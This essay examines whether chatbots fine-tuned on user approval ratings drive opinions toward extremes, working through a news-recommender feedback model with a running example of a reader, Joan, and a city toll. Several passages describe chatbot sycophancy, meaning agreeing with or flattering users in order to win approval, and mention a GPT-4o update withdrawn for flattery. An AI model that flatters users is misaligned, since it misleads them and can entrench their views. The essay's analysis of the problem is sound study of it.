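# Chatbots trained on user approval, and whether they push people toward extreme opinions

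## The question and the argument in four premises

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' reactions to answers, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two drafts, and use some of them to train the next version. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training may teach a chatbot to agree with them, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing may push people toward extreme opinions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the first half of this worry to work from 2022 that warned of echo chambers. The second half predates chatbots and comes from research on recommender systems, which pick articles, videos or products for each user based on that user's past behavior. In some mathematical models of these systems, users' opinions become more extreme.

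Suppose Joan is mildly in favour of a toll on cars entering her city. In January her news app shows her about as many articles for the toll as against it. She clicks on the favourable ones a little more often, the app records her clicks, and by spring most of the articles it shows her about the toll are favourable. Seeing the headlines makes her slightly more supportive, whether or not she opens the articles. As her support grows, she clicks on favourable articles even more often, and the app shows her more of them. By December she may be a committed supporter.

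Now suppose Joan has no news app and instead spends the year discussing the toll with a chatbot. She writes that the toll seems a good idea, the chatbot replies that her view is well founded, and she taps the thumbs-up. Another day its answer is mostly about night-shift workers who have to drive, and she taps the thumbs-down. The company combines her ratings with those of many other people and uses them to train the next version, which agrees with its users, including Joan, a bit more readily.

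The stories are similar, but the news app adapts to Joan in particular, within days, whereas her chatbot ratings are pooled with other people's and affect what she sees, if at all, through a model that everybody uses. The material also differs, because a search engine or feed filters what already exists, while a chatbot generates text on demand (Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*).

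### What can change in an opinion

Joan's opinion on the toll is measured from -1 (fully against) to +1 (fully for), and she starts at +0.3. The extremity of an opinion is its distance from the neutral point, 0. Joan's neighbour Peter starts at -0.3, so their opinions are equally extreme, and both are mild. Certainty is how sure a person is of their opinion, measured from 0 to 100. Polarisation is the distance between the opinions of people who began on opposite sides, so it applies only to two or more people. For Joan and Peter, it starts at 0.6.

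| | Joan | Peter | Extremity (Joan, Peter) | Distance between them | Certainty of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +0.3 | -0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 50 |
| Both become surer | +0.3 | -0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 80 |
| Both move outward | +0.6 | -0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 50 |
| Both end up clearly in favour | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Joan moves far out, Peter changes sides | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6 | 50 |

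If Joan and Peter only become more certain, nothing else in the table changes. If they end at +0.6 and -0.6, extremity and polarisation both double. If they both end at +0.6, extremity still doubles, but polarisation falls to zero. If Joan moves to +0.9 and Peter crosses to +0.3, her extremity triples, but the distance between them stays the same.

Certainty and extremity can also change separately in real people. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about the issues each participant cared about most. In one experiment, participants who read a mix of arguments for and against became less certain but did not change their positions. In another, a vitriolic attack made participants' positions more extreme but did not measurably change their scores on the scale used as a proxy for certainty.

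Researchers use the word "polarisation" for many things. Velez and Liu use "attitude polarisation" to mean the hardening of one person's position, which is a rise in extremity or certainty in the terms above. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) lists nine senses, beginning with spread, the highest opinion in a population minus the lowest. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that the countries that look polarised on one measure are generally not the ones that look polarised on another. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) also distinguishes affective polarisation, the dislike of the other camp, which can grow without anyone changing their opinion on any policy.

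Entrenchment is harder to see because Joan's number doesn't change. Suppose that in an ordinary year her colleagues, who drive to work, would have talked her down from +0.3 to +0.1. Instead she spends the year with a feed or a chatbot that only agrees with her. With nothing to pull her back toward the middle, she is still at +0.3 in December. A survey before and after would show no effect. Only a comparison with a similar person who had the ordinary year would reveal the 0.2 difference. That may well be a harm, but Joan has not become more extreme.

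### The forms of confirmation bias

Nearly every version of the worry appeals to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, prefer or trust what agrees with what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence" and uses the term for several narrower habits. For feeds and chatbots, it helps to distinguish between choosing agreeable content, rating it highly and believing it.

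People first choose what to read, and when they have the option, they pick material that agrees with their views. The meta-analysis *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009) found a moderate average preference of d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation. A reader with this bias still opens many articles from the other side.

Rating concerns material already in front of the person, whoever picked it. In Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), participants read arguments about affirmative action and gun control and judged those on their own side to be stronger. This can be reasonable, because, as *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out, someone whose view rests on many reliable sources has good reason to doubt a single text that contradicts them. The habit is harder to measure because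 people may also prefer one-sided arguments. Nickerson cites work by Baron in which many people rated them above two-sided ones. A chatbot answer that gives only Joan's side might therefore earn a better rating partly for being one-sided and partly for being on her side.

Believing is the most contested of the three. A person with this bias shifts further in response to evidence for their own side than to equally good evidence for the other. Taber and Lodge gave students a balanced set of arguments, and many ended up with stronger attitudes than they started with. Velez and Liu tested for the same effect using arguments about people's most deeply held positions, which should have made it more likely to appear. They found it only when the counterarguments were hostile and abusive. Milder counterarguments didn't harden attitudes and sometimes moderated them a little. These experiments also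 tested how people react to opposing or mixed arguments, which an agreeable chatbot doesn't supply, so they are only indirect evidence about its effects.

In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants preferred sources that leaned toward good news, apparently without finding them more credible. They also believed good predictions more readily than bad ones. The experiments concerned pleasant and unpleasant news rather than agreement and disagreement, but they show why a finding about what people choose is weak evidence about what they believe.

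The feed story needs only the choosing habit. In the model of Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, every headline moves the reader by the same rule, and her bias acts only through her clicks. The claim that users reward a chatbot for agreeing needs the rating habit. The claim that agreement then changes the user may need no bias at all, though it seems to need biased believing. Batista and Griffiths consider a Bayesian reasoner, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. She takes a chatbot's examples for a fair sample when in fact they follow from her own hypothesis, and she grows steadily more confident without getting closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where the chatbot states only facts and the user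 knows that it may be flattering her. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, though, the person becomes more certain of a hypothesis she already had, which leaves open whether Joan would also move from +0.3 to +0.6.

### How a feed and a chatbot learn

Engagement is whatever behaviour a platform counts as use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. Joan produces it without meaning to give feedback. An approval rating is an explicit reaction to an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers.

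A recommender designed to get clicks has to balance exploitation against exploration. Suppose Joan has clicked on seven of ten favourable items and one of two critical ones. Sending her another favourable item is exploitation, because she has clicked on those at a higher rate so far. It may still be useful to explore by sending a critical one, since two items are little evidence and her taste may have changed.

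A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece and has a very large number of adjustable values. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, adjusting those values to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. This training goes through more answers than people could ever rate, so companies commonly use a set of human ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a new answer would get. They then fine-tune the chatbot's model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Batzner and colleagues say that models trained this way learn to optimise for human approval, and that the approved answer is not always the true or helpful one.

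Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when correction or qualification is called for. By this definition, an answer that agrees with Joan is not sycophantic if the toll is a good idea. Batzner and colleagues complain that researchers struggle to tell sycophancy from personalisation, and that none of the measurements they reviewed covered how human users perceive the answers.

Agreement also comes in degrees. Mirroring means supplying content at the user's current position, which is +0.3 for Joan. Overshoot means supplying content on her side but further out, such as at +0.7. If Joan's new opinion is an average of what she thought and what she hears, mirroring leaves her at +0.3 and only overshoot moves her outward.

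A system forms a closed loop with its user when it learns from the user's reactions and its output changes that same user. Joan's news app forms such a loop if its headlines affect her. The dispute is over whether a chatbot does too.

### The argument

Authors often assert the loop for chatbots in a few sentences. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that prompts in which users showed inflated confidence in themselves drew answers nearly twice as sycophantic as prompts proposing something unethical. It goes on to describe a user who gets affirmation, returns with a similar query and gets affirmation again, until the chatbot has become an echo chamber. The scores measure answers to prompts; the returning user is an inference. Many people found the inference easier to accept after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model because it flattered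 users. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.
2. Training on those ratings makes the chatbot agree more.
3. The agreement moves users' opinions outward, away from 0.
4. The moved opinions lead the chatbot further in the same direction.

Therefore a chatbot that learns from its users' approval will carry their opinions further and further toward the extremes.

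Premise 1 is false if users shown two answers of equal accuracy, length and tone pick the one that agrees with them no more than half the time. It would also not support the argument if users liked agreement only when it was correct, because their ratings would then reward accuracy.

To refute premise 2, someone would have to give a model the same prompts before and after training on ratings and find no increase in agreement. That could happen even if the ratings favor agreement, because a reward model also learns other qualities people like, such as clarity or correctness, and the company can add measures to offset the bias.

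Testing premise 3 requires a control group. The premise is false if people who discuss the toll with an agreeable chatbot end up no further from 0 than people who do not, even if they become more certain or more entrenched in their views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has roughly the right design for this test. It compares both an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a control condition, and it reports certainty and polarisation separately.

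Premise 4 gets the least attention, and it could fail quite easily. Joan rewards praise of the toll and Peter rewards criticism of it, so the model learns nothing about tolls from their pooled ratings. But both reward agreement, and a model can learn to agree with whoever is asking just as well from Joan at +0.3 as from Joan at +0.6. If so, her move from +0.3 to +0.6 adds nothing to the next round of training. It might still affect the chatbot in another way, for example if she now words her questions more strongly and the answers follow her wording.

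The conclusion needs all four premises. If premise 1 or 2 is false, the chatbot may still be agreeable, but not because of user ratings. If premise 3 is false, the chatbot flatters Joan but doesn't change her view of the toll. If premise 4 is false, the chatbot shifts her view once, perhaps from +0.3 to +0.4, but there is no loop to shift it further. Even someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated the four as independent, would put the chance that all of them are true at about 41%.

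The counterpart of premise 4 is much easier to satisfy for a news feed. Rossi and colleagues describe a reader who becomes more likely to click on a headline from her own side as her opinion becomes more extreme, so her next click can give the recommender evidence that her opinion has changed.

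## A news recommender and a biased reader

Rossi and colleagues model one reader, one issue and one news aggregator. At each step the aggregator shows the reader a single article, either fully for (+1) or fully against (-1) the issue. She clicks on the headline or ignores it, and her opinion moves a little. The aggregator records whether she clicked and picks the next article. The model has only three rules, which set how her opinion moves, when she clicks and how the aggregator picks articles.

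### The reader

Write o(t) for her opinion at step t and p(t) for the position of the article she gets. Her next opinion is

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

The weights α, β and γ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the new opinion is a weighted average of her starting opinion, her current opinion and the article's position. The α term keeps pulling her back toward her starting opinion, however long she reads. The weight β sets how much her current opinion counts, and γ does the same for each article.

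Suppose Joan starts at +0.30 on the toll and has α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, weights that Rossi and colleagues use in their simulations. Her first article moves her to +0.405 if it favours the toll and to +0.105 if it opposes it. The outward push comes from the articles, which all sit at +1 or -1, so every favourable one is more extreme than a mild supporter's opinion.

The second rule gives her confirmation bias. She clicks with probability

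½ + ½·o(t)·p(t)

At +0.30, Joan clicks on 65% of favourable articles and 35% of unfavourable ones. A neutral reader clicks on half of each, and a reader at +1 clicks on every favourable article and no others. The rule comes from *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012), which uses red and blue books instead of articles. In that paper, a biased person who owns 65% red books accepts a recommended red book 65% of the time and a blue one 35%.

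A headline moves Joan's opinion whether or not she clicks on it. Rossi and colleagues defend this assumption partly with psychological research suggesting that people often change their minds based on minimal information and superficial judgements. Their better reason is that the assumption isolates the cause of any shift in her opinion. Joan absorbs favourable and unfavourable headlines by the same rule, so if the aggregator picked articles by tossing a coin, their effects would cancel out on average. Her bias can affect her opinion only by changing what she clicks on, and therefore which articles she is shown. If she ends up further to one side than a coin-toss feed would have left her, the recommender's choices must be responsible.

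In the main model of Dandekar and colleagues, the bias is in the people, who give extra weight to evidence that agrees with them. A sufficiently biased person drifts to one extreme even if their mix of sources never changes and no recommender is involved. If Joan also had that bias, it would be hard to tell how much of her change in opinion the feed caused.

### The recommender

The aggregator's recommender tracks the share of favourable articles that Joan has clicked on so far, and the same share for unfavourable articles. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1-ε and one from the other side with probability ε, where ε is a small number, usually 0.05 in the simulations. If the two shares are equal, it picks a side at random. It starts by showing one article of each kind in random order.

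This is a version of the ε-greedy rule, a standard answer to the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and has to divide their coins between the best machine so far and the others. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of articles for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the usual form of the rule, the system picks at random with probability ε. Rossi and colleagues call theirs "2ε-greedy" because picking at random 10% of the time results in showing the trailing side 5% of the time.

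With ordinary slot machines, ε-greedy keeps trying every option, so its estimates eventually converge on the true payouts, as Li and colleagues explain. But Joan's "payouts" aren't fixed. How often she clicks on each side's articles depends on her opinion, which depends on the articles she has seen, so a wrong estimate of her clicks can become right.

There is about a 5% chance that she gets a favourable article first and ignores it, then gets an unfavourable one and clicks. She is then at +0.18, still in favour of the toll, but the recommender's click rates are 0% for favourable articles and 100% for unfavourable ones. Unfavourable articles will keep the higher rate until she clicks on a favourable one, and she now sees those only one time in twenty. The next unfavourable headline takes her to +0.02 and the one after that to -0.09, where she really is more likely to click on unfavourable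 articles.

After one article from each side, the favourable side leads in about 41% of cases and the unfavourable side in about 13%, counting both orders together. The rest are ties. An early lead can still be reversed. In one simulated run that Rossi and colleagues show, most of the early articles are unfavourable, but the favourable side still wins.

### Two places to end up

Suppose the favourable side takes the lead and keeps it. Joan then gets +1 with probability 1-ε and -1 with probability ε, so the average position of her articles is 1-2ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.90. In the long run her average opinion stops changing. Call it m. Putting m on both sides of the update rule gives

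m = α·o(0) + β·m + γ(1-2ε)

and since 1-β equals α+γ,

m = (α·o(0) + γ(1-2ε)) / (α+γ)

If the unfavourable side leads instead, the average article is at -(1-2ε), and the plus sign before γ becomes a minus. Joan's two possible long-run opinions are therefore

- (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90) / 0.30 = +0.60 if the favourable side leads
- (0.15 × 0.30 - 0.15 × 0.90) / 0.30 = -0.30 if the unfavourable side leads

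Under the click rule, the reader's overall click rate is ½ + ½(1-2ε)m when the favourable side is in the lead. At m = +0.60, she clicks on 80% of favourable articles, which make up 95% of what she sees, and on 20% of the rest, so her overall rate is 0.77. When the unfavourable side is in the lead, the rate is ½ - ½(1-2ε)m, which is 0.635 at m = -0.30.

These are averages over time. In a run that settles on the favourable side, Joan's opinion is usually near +0.65, the value it would reach if she saw only favourable articles. An occasional unfavourable article lowers it to around +0.35, and it recovers over the following steps.

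For comparison, Rossi and colleagues set ε to 0.5, which makes every choice a coin toss. The average article is then at 0, and Joan's long-run opinion is α·o(0)/(α+γ), or +0.15, which is milder than her starting opinion. Her click rate is 0.50, as it would be for any reader with a random feed, because her extra clicks on one kind of article are offset by fewer clicks on the other. Her long-run opinion is 0.45 higher with the favourable feed than with the random one. Of that difference, 0.30 is movement away from her starting opinion, and 0.15 is the moderation that the random feed would have produced.

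One side stays in the lead if Joan keeps clicking on its articles at a higher rate. At a long-run opinion of m, she clicks on a share ½ + ½m of favourable articles and ½ - ½m of unfavourable ones, a difference of m. A favourable lead therefore sustains itself if it produces a positive m, and an unfavourable lead if it produces a negative one. Joan's two outcomes, +0.60 and -0.30, both meet this condition. The recommender's figures also cover her whole history, so a single click can decide the lead after two articles, but a few unusual clicks barely change the figures after a thousand.

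A reader with a stronger starting opinion may have only one possible outcome. For an unfavourable lead to last, α·o(0) - γ(1-2ε) has to be negative, which means that

o(0) < γ(1-2ε)/α

Beyond this threshold, only the side the reader already agrees with can win in the long run. With Joan's weights the threshold is 0.90, so readers with almost any starting opinion could end up on either side. Rossi and colleagues also simulate a reader with α = 0.20, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.10, for whom the threshold is 0.45. If this reader starts at +0.60, even a feed that is 95% unfavourable leaves her at +0.10. She still clicks on favourable articles slightly more often, and this eventually shows up in the click figures. Joan starts at +0.30, so she could be moved to the unfavourable side unless her starting opinion weighed more than three times as much as an article.

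Within the threshold, a reader's final opinion depends on chance. Two readers with Joan's weights and starting opinion can end up 0.90 apart because of a few early clicks. This gap, 2γ(1-2ε)/(α+γ), doesn't depend on where they started.

Averages over many readers can hide these changes in opinion. The midpoint between +0.60 and -0.30 is +0.15, exactly where random articles would leave Joan. If half of a large group of readers like her ended at each value, their average opinion would show no effect of personalisation. Rossi and colleagues therefore analyse the two kinds of run separately. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, found a stronger version of the problem in a population model where articles can take any position. Individual readers' opinions can move a long way while the whole distribution of opinions looks the same as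 before.

Rossi and colleagues call a run polarising if the reader ends up further from zero, meaning more extreme. The distance between two readers can shrink at the same time. Joan starts at 0.30 and Peter, who has the same weights, starts at -0.30. If Joan crosses over to -0.30 and Peter moves to -0.60, Peter is more extreme than before and Joan is exactly as extreme, but the distance between them has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30.

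### What the extra clicks cost

A company that dislikes these effects can raise ε, which brings in more articles from the trailing side. For Joan the formulas give:

| ε | Opinion if the favourable side leads | Click rate | Opinion if the unfavourable side leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.64 | 0.81 | -0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | +0.60 | 0.77 | -0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.25 | +0.40 | 0.60 | -0.10 | 0.525 |
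| 0.40 | +0.25 | 0.525 | cannot last | |
| 0.50 (random) | +0.15 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.50 |

More exploration means less effect on her opinion and fewer clicks. To make the exchange exact, Rossi and colleagues compare each long-run result with what random articles would produce. The opinion distortion D is the difference in opinion:

D = ±γ(1-2ε)/(α+γ)

It is positive if the favourable side leads and negative if the unfavourable side does. The click gain G is the difference in click rate. With the favourable side in the lead,

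G = ½(1-2ε)m

Both quantities contain ε. But m is just the random-feed opinion plus the distortion, α·o(0)/(α+γ) + D, and the definition of D can be turned round to give 1-2ε = D(α+γ)/γ. Substituting both into the formula for G leaves

G = ½(α/γ)·o(0)·D + ½((α+γ)/γ)·D²

and ε has dropped out. The same formula holds when the unfavourable side leads. For Joan it becomes G = 0.15D + D². A distortion of +0.45 gives a gain of 0.27, which takes her click rate from 0.50 to 0.77, and a distortion of -0.45 gives 0.135.

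So for a given reader and leading side, each amount of distortion D goes with one click gain G, and G is zero when D is zero. The company can choose a point on this curve by setting ε, but ε doesn't affect the curve's shape, which depends only on the reader's weights and starting opinion.

The curve is also steeper at the top, so the first reductions in distortion lower the click gain more than later reductions of the same size. When ε rises from 0.05 to 0.25, Joan's distortion falls by 44%, from 0.45 to 0.25, while the click gain falls by 63%, from 0.27 to 0.10.

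If Joan's opinion were stuck at +0.15 and the recommender sent her 95% favourable articles, her click rate would rise by only 0.0675, because the articles would match her opinion better. The other 0.2025 of the 0.27 gain, three quarters of it, comes from the feed changing her opinion so that she agrees with more of what she sees. The recommender's rule is to show whichever side has done better so far, and this changes her opinion even though the rule neither aims at that change nor measures it.

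In the model, exploration has little benefit once the favourable side leads. On a real platform, it can also reveal interests that the system has missed. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, tested this for four weeks on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, by making about 6% of the videos exploratory. Engagement fell by 0.53% when the recommender didn't learn from users' reactions to these videos. When it did, how much people watched and how often they returned didn't change significantly. In the model, moving from no exploration to 6% random articles would reduce Joan's clicks by about 4% if the favourable side led.

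In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) report from Google that ordinary tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement and miss the long-term benefits. This suggests that the model's assumed loss from exploration may be too large. The comparison is loose, because the exploratory videos came from unfamiliar creators whom the system had picked as promising, and had nothing to do with opposing views.

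In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) reproduce the trade-off in a simpler simulation with 100 users and 30 steps. They call random exploration a crude way of handling it, and would rather require a minimum share of each viewpoint and let the recommender choose the most relevant items within that limit. The recommender might then show Joan an article against the toll that still interests her because it is about her own street.

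### Which readers become more extreme

Joan moves outward when the favourable side leads, but not every reader does. Take anyone who starts on the positive side and whose own side wins. Her long-run opinion is further out than her starting opinion if

(α·o(0) + γ(1-2ε)) / (α+γ) > o(0)

Multiplying both sides by α+γ and cancelling α·o(0) leaves o(0) < 1-2ε. Rossi and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from their formula. By symmetry, the same limit applies to negative opinions, so on the agreeing side an opinion becomes more extreme only if its starting extremity is below 1-2ε. The reader's weights affect how far her opinion moves, but not its direction.

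With ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.90. A reader with Joan's weights who starts at +0.95 ends at +0.925, slightly milder than before, because her final opinion is an average of her starting opinion and her feed, which averages 0.90. A random feed would have brought her in to +0.475, so the recommender still had a large effect by keeping her from moderating further. For Joan, who starts at +0.30, the agreeing feed stops pushing outward when ε reaches 0.35, which is when about a third of her articles come from the other side.

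Readers who cross over end up more extreme than they began only if their starting extremity is below γ(1-2ε)/(2α+γ). With Joan's weights this limit is 0.30, which is why she ends at -0.30, as far from zero as she started. Someone who starts at +0.50 and crosses over ends at -0.20.

Without the anchor (α = 0), every reader's long-run opinion is +0.90 or -0.90, however mild it was at first. De Pasquale and colleagues' simpler model has no anchor, and without exploration its users reach the extremes. How extreme the loop makes people therefore depends heavily on how strongly their original views hold them back, and neither model measures that in real readers.

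### The simulations

The derivation assumes that one side leads from the third article onward, which isn't true of every run. Rossi and colleagues therefore checked the formulas by simulation. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of 21 starting opinions from -1 to +1. Each run had 1,000 articles for a reader with Joan's weights and 5,000 for the reader with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10. The average opinions in these runs cluster around the two predicted values. The simulations also match the threshold well. When the second reader starts between -0.45 and +0.45, either side can win, and outside that range the side she starts on wins.

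In a large majority of runs, this second reader ended with a more extreme opinion than they started with. According to the conditions above, the exceptions are readers who start beyond 0.90 and readers who start between 0.18 and 0.45 and cross over.

They also tried 116 combinations of the three weights, again with 1,000 runs each. For a neutral reader, each side won about half the time. The average click rate rose from 0.5 when articles had no influence on the reader to about 0.9 when her starting opinion had none. For a reader starting at +0.33, the favourable side won between half and all of the runs, depending on the weights, and there was a sharp boundary beyond which the unfavourable side could no longer win. Another 100 runs for each of 17 values of ε reproduced the curve linking click gain to distortion.

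All of this confirms the algebra, but it can't show whether real readers behave like the simulated one. In slides from 2022, Rossi and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and hard to validate, partly because good data on the whole feedback loop is scarce. They also say that justifying the assumptions behind their analysis is an open problem.

### One reader, one issue, no friends

The limits Rossi and colleagues stress most come from having a single reader, Joan. A real recommender would use other people's clicks to guess what she will like, but this one can't. Joan also has nobody to talk to, so only articles can change her opinion. They cite Facebook studies that found that users' social connections filtered political content more than the platform's algorithm did.

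Later models relax these limits, with mixed results. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) let readers influence each other, but their recommender shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does. If it maximises engagement one step at a time, it recommends the average of its users' current opinions, so maximising engagement doesn't push its first recommendation toward an extreme.

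Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate many users who each have a personal video feed and can like, dislike or ignore what they see. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to become polarised, while those already polarised did not become more polarised. Recommending videos for their overall popularity reduced polarisation, an effect that a model with one reader can't produce.

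*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a social network and several linked topics. Its recommender plans ahead, with an objective that rewards engagement and penalises polarisation. If the penalties are too weak relative to the reward, the best strategy under that objective can make opinions unstable, or there may be no best strategy.

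Rossi and colleagues assume that every headline influences Joan, whether or not she clicks on it. They call this simplification cautious, arguing that the bias in her opinion would be stronger if only the articles she clicked on could influence her. Whether that is true depends on what effect a skipped article has. If it has no effect, and its weight of 0.15 goes to her current opinion instead, random articles leave her at +0.30 on average rather than +0.15, which is a stronger bias. But a feed that is 95% favourable then takes her to +0.59 at most, slightly less than the +0.60 she reaches when every headline counts, because the favourable articles she skips no longer move her.

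The click rule also simplifies by assuming that people click on what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues note that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. If Joan clicked mostly on articles that made her angry, the same recommender would fill her feed with arguments against the toll, and under the model's update rule she would come to agree with them.

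## When the loop makes opinions extreme and when it only holds them in place

Joan supports the toll only mildly, but the aggregator in Rossi and colleagues' model has no mildly favourable article to send her. Some of her move from +0.30 to +0.60 may therefore be due to the limited range of articles.

The update rule settles part of this. If q is the average position of her articles, whatever their range, the formula for her long-run opinion becomes

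m = (α·o(0) + γ·q) / (α+γ)

So her opinion ends up more extreme than it began only if her articles are, on average, more extreme than her starting opinion, and repetition doesn't change that. Dandekar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for groups. When people keep averaging their opinions with their neighbours', the total disagreement between neighbours (a weighted sum of squared differences) never grows, even if everyone associates mainly with like-minded people.

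So it matters a great deal which articles a recommender would choose if it had the full range. Rossi and colleagues don't work this out, but each result below follows from their update rule in a line or two.

### Mirroring and overshoot

Suppose the aggregator can send articles at any position from -1 to +1, and the click probability is still ½ + ½·o·p. Joan, whose opinion is +0.30, clicks on 54.5% of articles at +0.30, 60.5% at +0.70 and 65% at +1. Any reader with a positive opinion, even one at +0.01, is most likely to click on articles at +1. Adding moderate articles therefore makes no difference, because a recommender that maximises clicks wouldn't send them.

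This is overshoot, and it follows from the click rule. The rule is reasonable when there are only two kinds of article. Applied to articles across a full range of opinion, it implies that a mild supporter would rather read a fanatic than someone who shares her exact view, which is a much stronger claim.

Lanzetti and colleagues assume the opposite: the closer an article is to the reader's opinion, the more she likes it. The best article is then at p = o, which is mirroring, and the update rule becomes

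o(t+1) = α·o(0) + (β+γ)·o(t)

The weights still sum to 1, so if Joan starts at +0.30 she stays there. If an argument with a colleague moves her, she drifts back. The mirroring feed entrenches her opinion by replacing the balanced news that would have brought her down to +0.15, but it doesn't push her in either direction.

Between these cases is a reader who likes articles slightly more committed than she is, by a fixed step d. For a supporter, p = o + d, and her long-run opinion satisfies

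m = α·o(0) + β·m + γ(m + d)

Since 1-β-γ = α, this gives

m = o(0) + γd/α

With Joan's weights and d = 0.1, she ends at +0.40. The articles move outward with her, but her anchor limits her total shift to the size of the step, because her α and γ are equal.

A platform may also weigh extremity against closeness. Mariano and Frasca reward the product of opinion and recommendation, as the click rule does, but subtract a penalty for the squared distance between the two and another for strong recommendations. For one reader and the next article only, the quantity to maximise is

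e·o·p - c·(p-o)² - s·p²

where e, c and s are the weights on engagement, closeness and strength. The best article is at p = k·o, with

k = (e + 2c) / (2c + 2s)

If e is larger than 2s, k is above 1 and the recommender overshoots. A larger closeness penalty, c, shrinks the overshoot but never removes it. With e = 1, c = 1 and s = 0.25, k is 1.2, so Joan's articles are always 20% more extreme than her opinion, which settles at +0.375. If k reached 2, her anchor could no longer balance the push. Her opinion would climb until the articles reached +1, then settle at +0.65.

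| What Joan gets | Average position of her articles | Her long-run opinion | The same without an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced news | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Articles at her own position | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Articles 20% further out than she is | +0.45 | +0.375 | +1 |
| Articles 0.1 further out than she is | +0.50 | +0.40 | +1 |
| 95% of articles at +1, the rest at -1 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.90 |

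The last column shifts the weight on her starting opinion to her current opinion. Mirroring still leaves her where she was, but any steady overshoot now eventually takes her to the end of the scale. With a step of 0.1, each article moves her by 0.015, so 40 articles bring her to +0.90. That is further than the one-sided feed takes her, since that feed still includes some articles against the toll.

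In this model, a feed that mirrors a user's opinion holds it in place, while a feed that overshoots it makes it more extreme. Exploration has a different effect in each case. If balanced news replaces one in ten of the mirrored articles, Joan's opinion moves from +0.30 to about +0.27, slightly milder than where she began.

### When individuals move and the population doesn't

The recommender in Lanzetti and colleagues' model can't mirror readers' opinions, because its only data is how well each past article did. It repeats the position that has earned the best reaction so far, and every T steps it tries a new one, drawn at random from a fixed supply. The readers follow the same update rule as Joan, except that opinions and articles can take any value, with no limit at 1.

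As a result, the platform mirrors readers poorly. In the extreme case, where it stops exploring after the start, every later article a reader gets has the same position as their first. With Joan's weights, a reader's final opinion lies halfway between their starting opinion and that position. If Joan's first article is at -0.50, she ends at -0.10, although the platform would have gotten a better reaction with articles at +0.30.

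Now take a whole population without exploration. Suppose that starting opinions and article positions follow the same bell curve, centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. Lanzetti and colleagues show that the final opinions also follow a bell curve centred on 0, with standard deviation

σ·√(η² + (1-η)²), where η = α/(1-β)

and that the average squared shift of an individual is 2(1-η)²σ².

As the anchor weight α goes to zero, so does η, and everyone ends up at the position of their first article. Because the articles have the same distribution as the original opinions, the final distribution of opinions is identical to the original one. But the root-mean-square shift in individual opinions is 1.41σ. In a population with a standard deviation of 0.30, that is 0.42, more than enough to move Joan to Peter's side. If Joan and Peter swapped opinions, a survey would still find one mild supporter and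 one mild opponent.

The result holds only when the anchor is weak. With Joan's weights, η is 0.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.71σ, so a survey would detect a change, but toward milder opinions. The simulations set α to 0, 0.1 or 0.2. When α was small, the settings that moved individuals most changed the overall distribution least. This pattern faded as α grew.

The match between the supply of articles and the audience also matters. In another simulation, 5,000 readers started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the articles centred on 0. Most readers shifted downward, and so did the distribution. The model gives everyone the same weights and leaves out influence between readers, so it shows that stable polls can hide large individual shifts, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

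### Readers who weigh evidence unevenly

So far Joan's bias has affected only her clicks. In Dandekar and colleagues' main model, her bias affects how she weighs evidence, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

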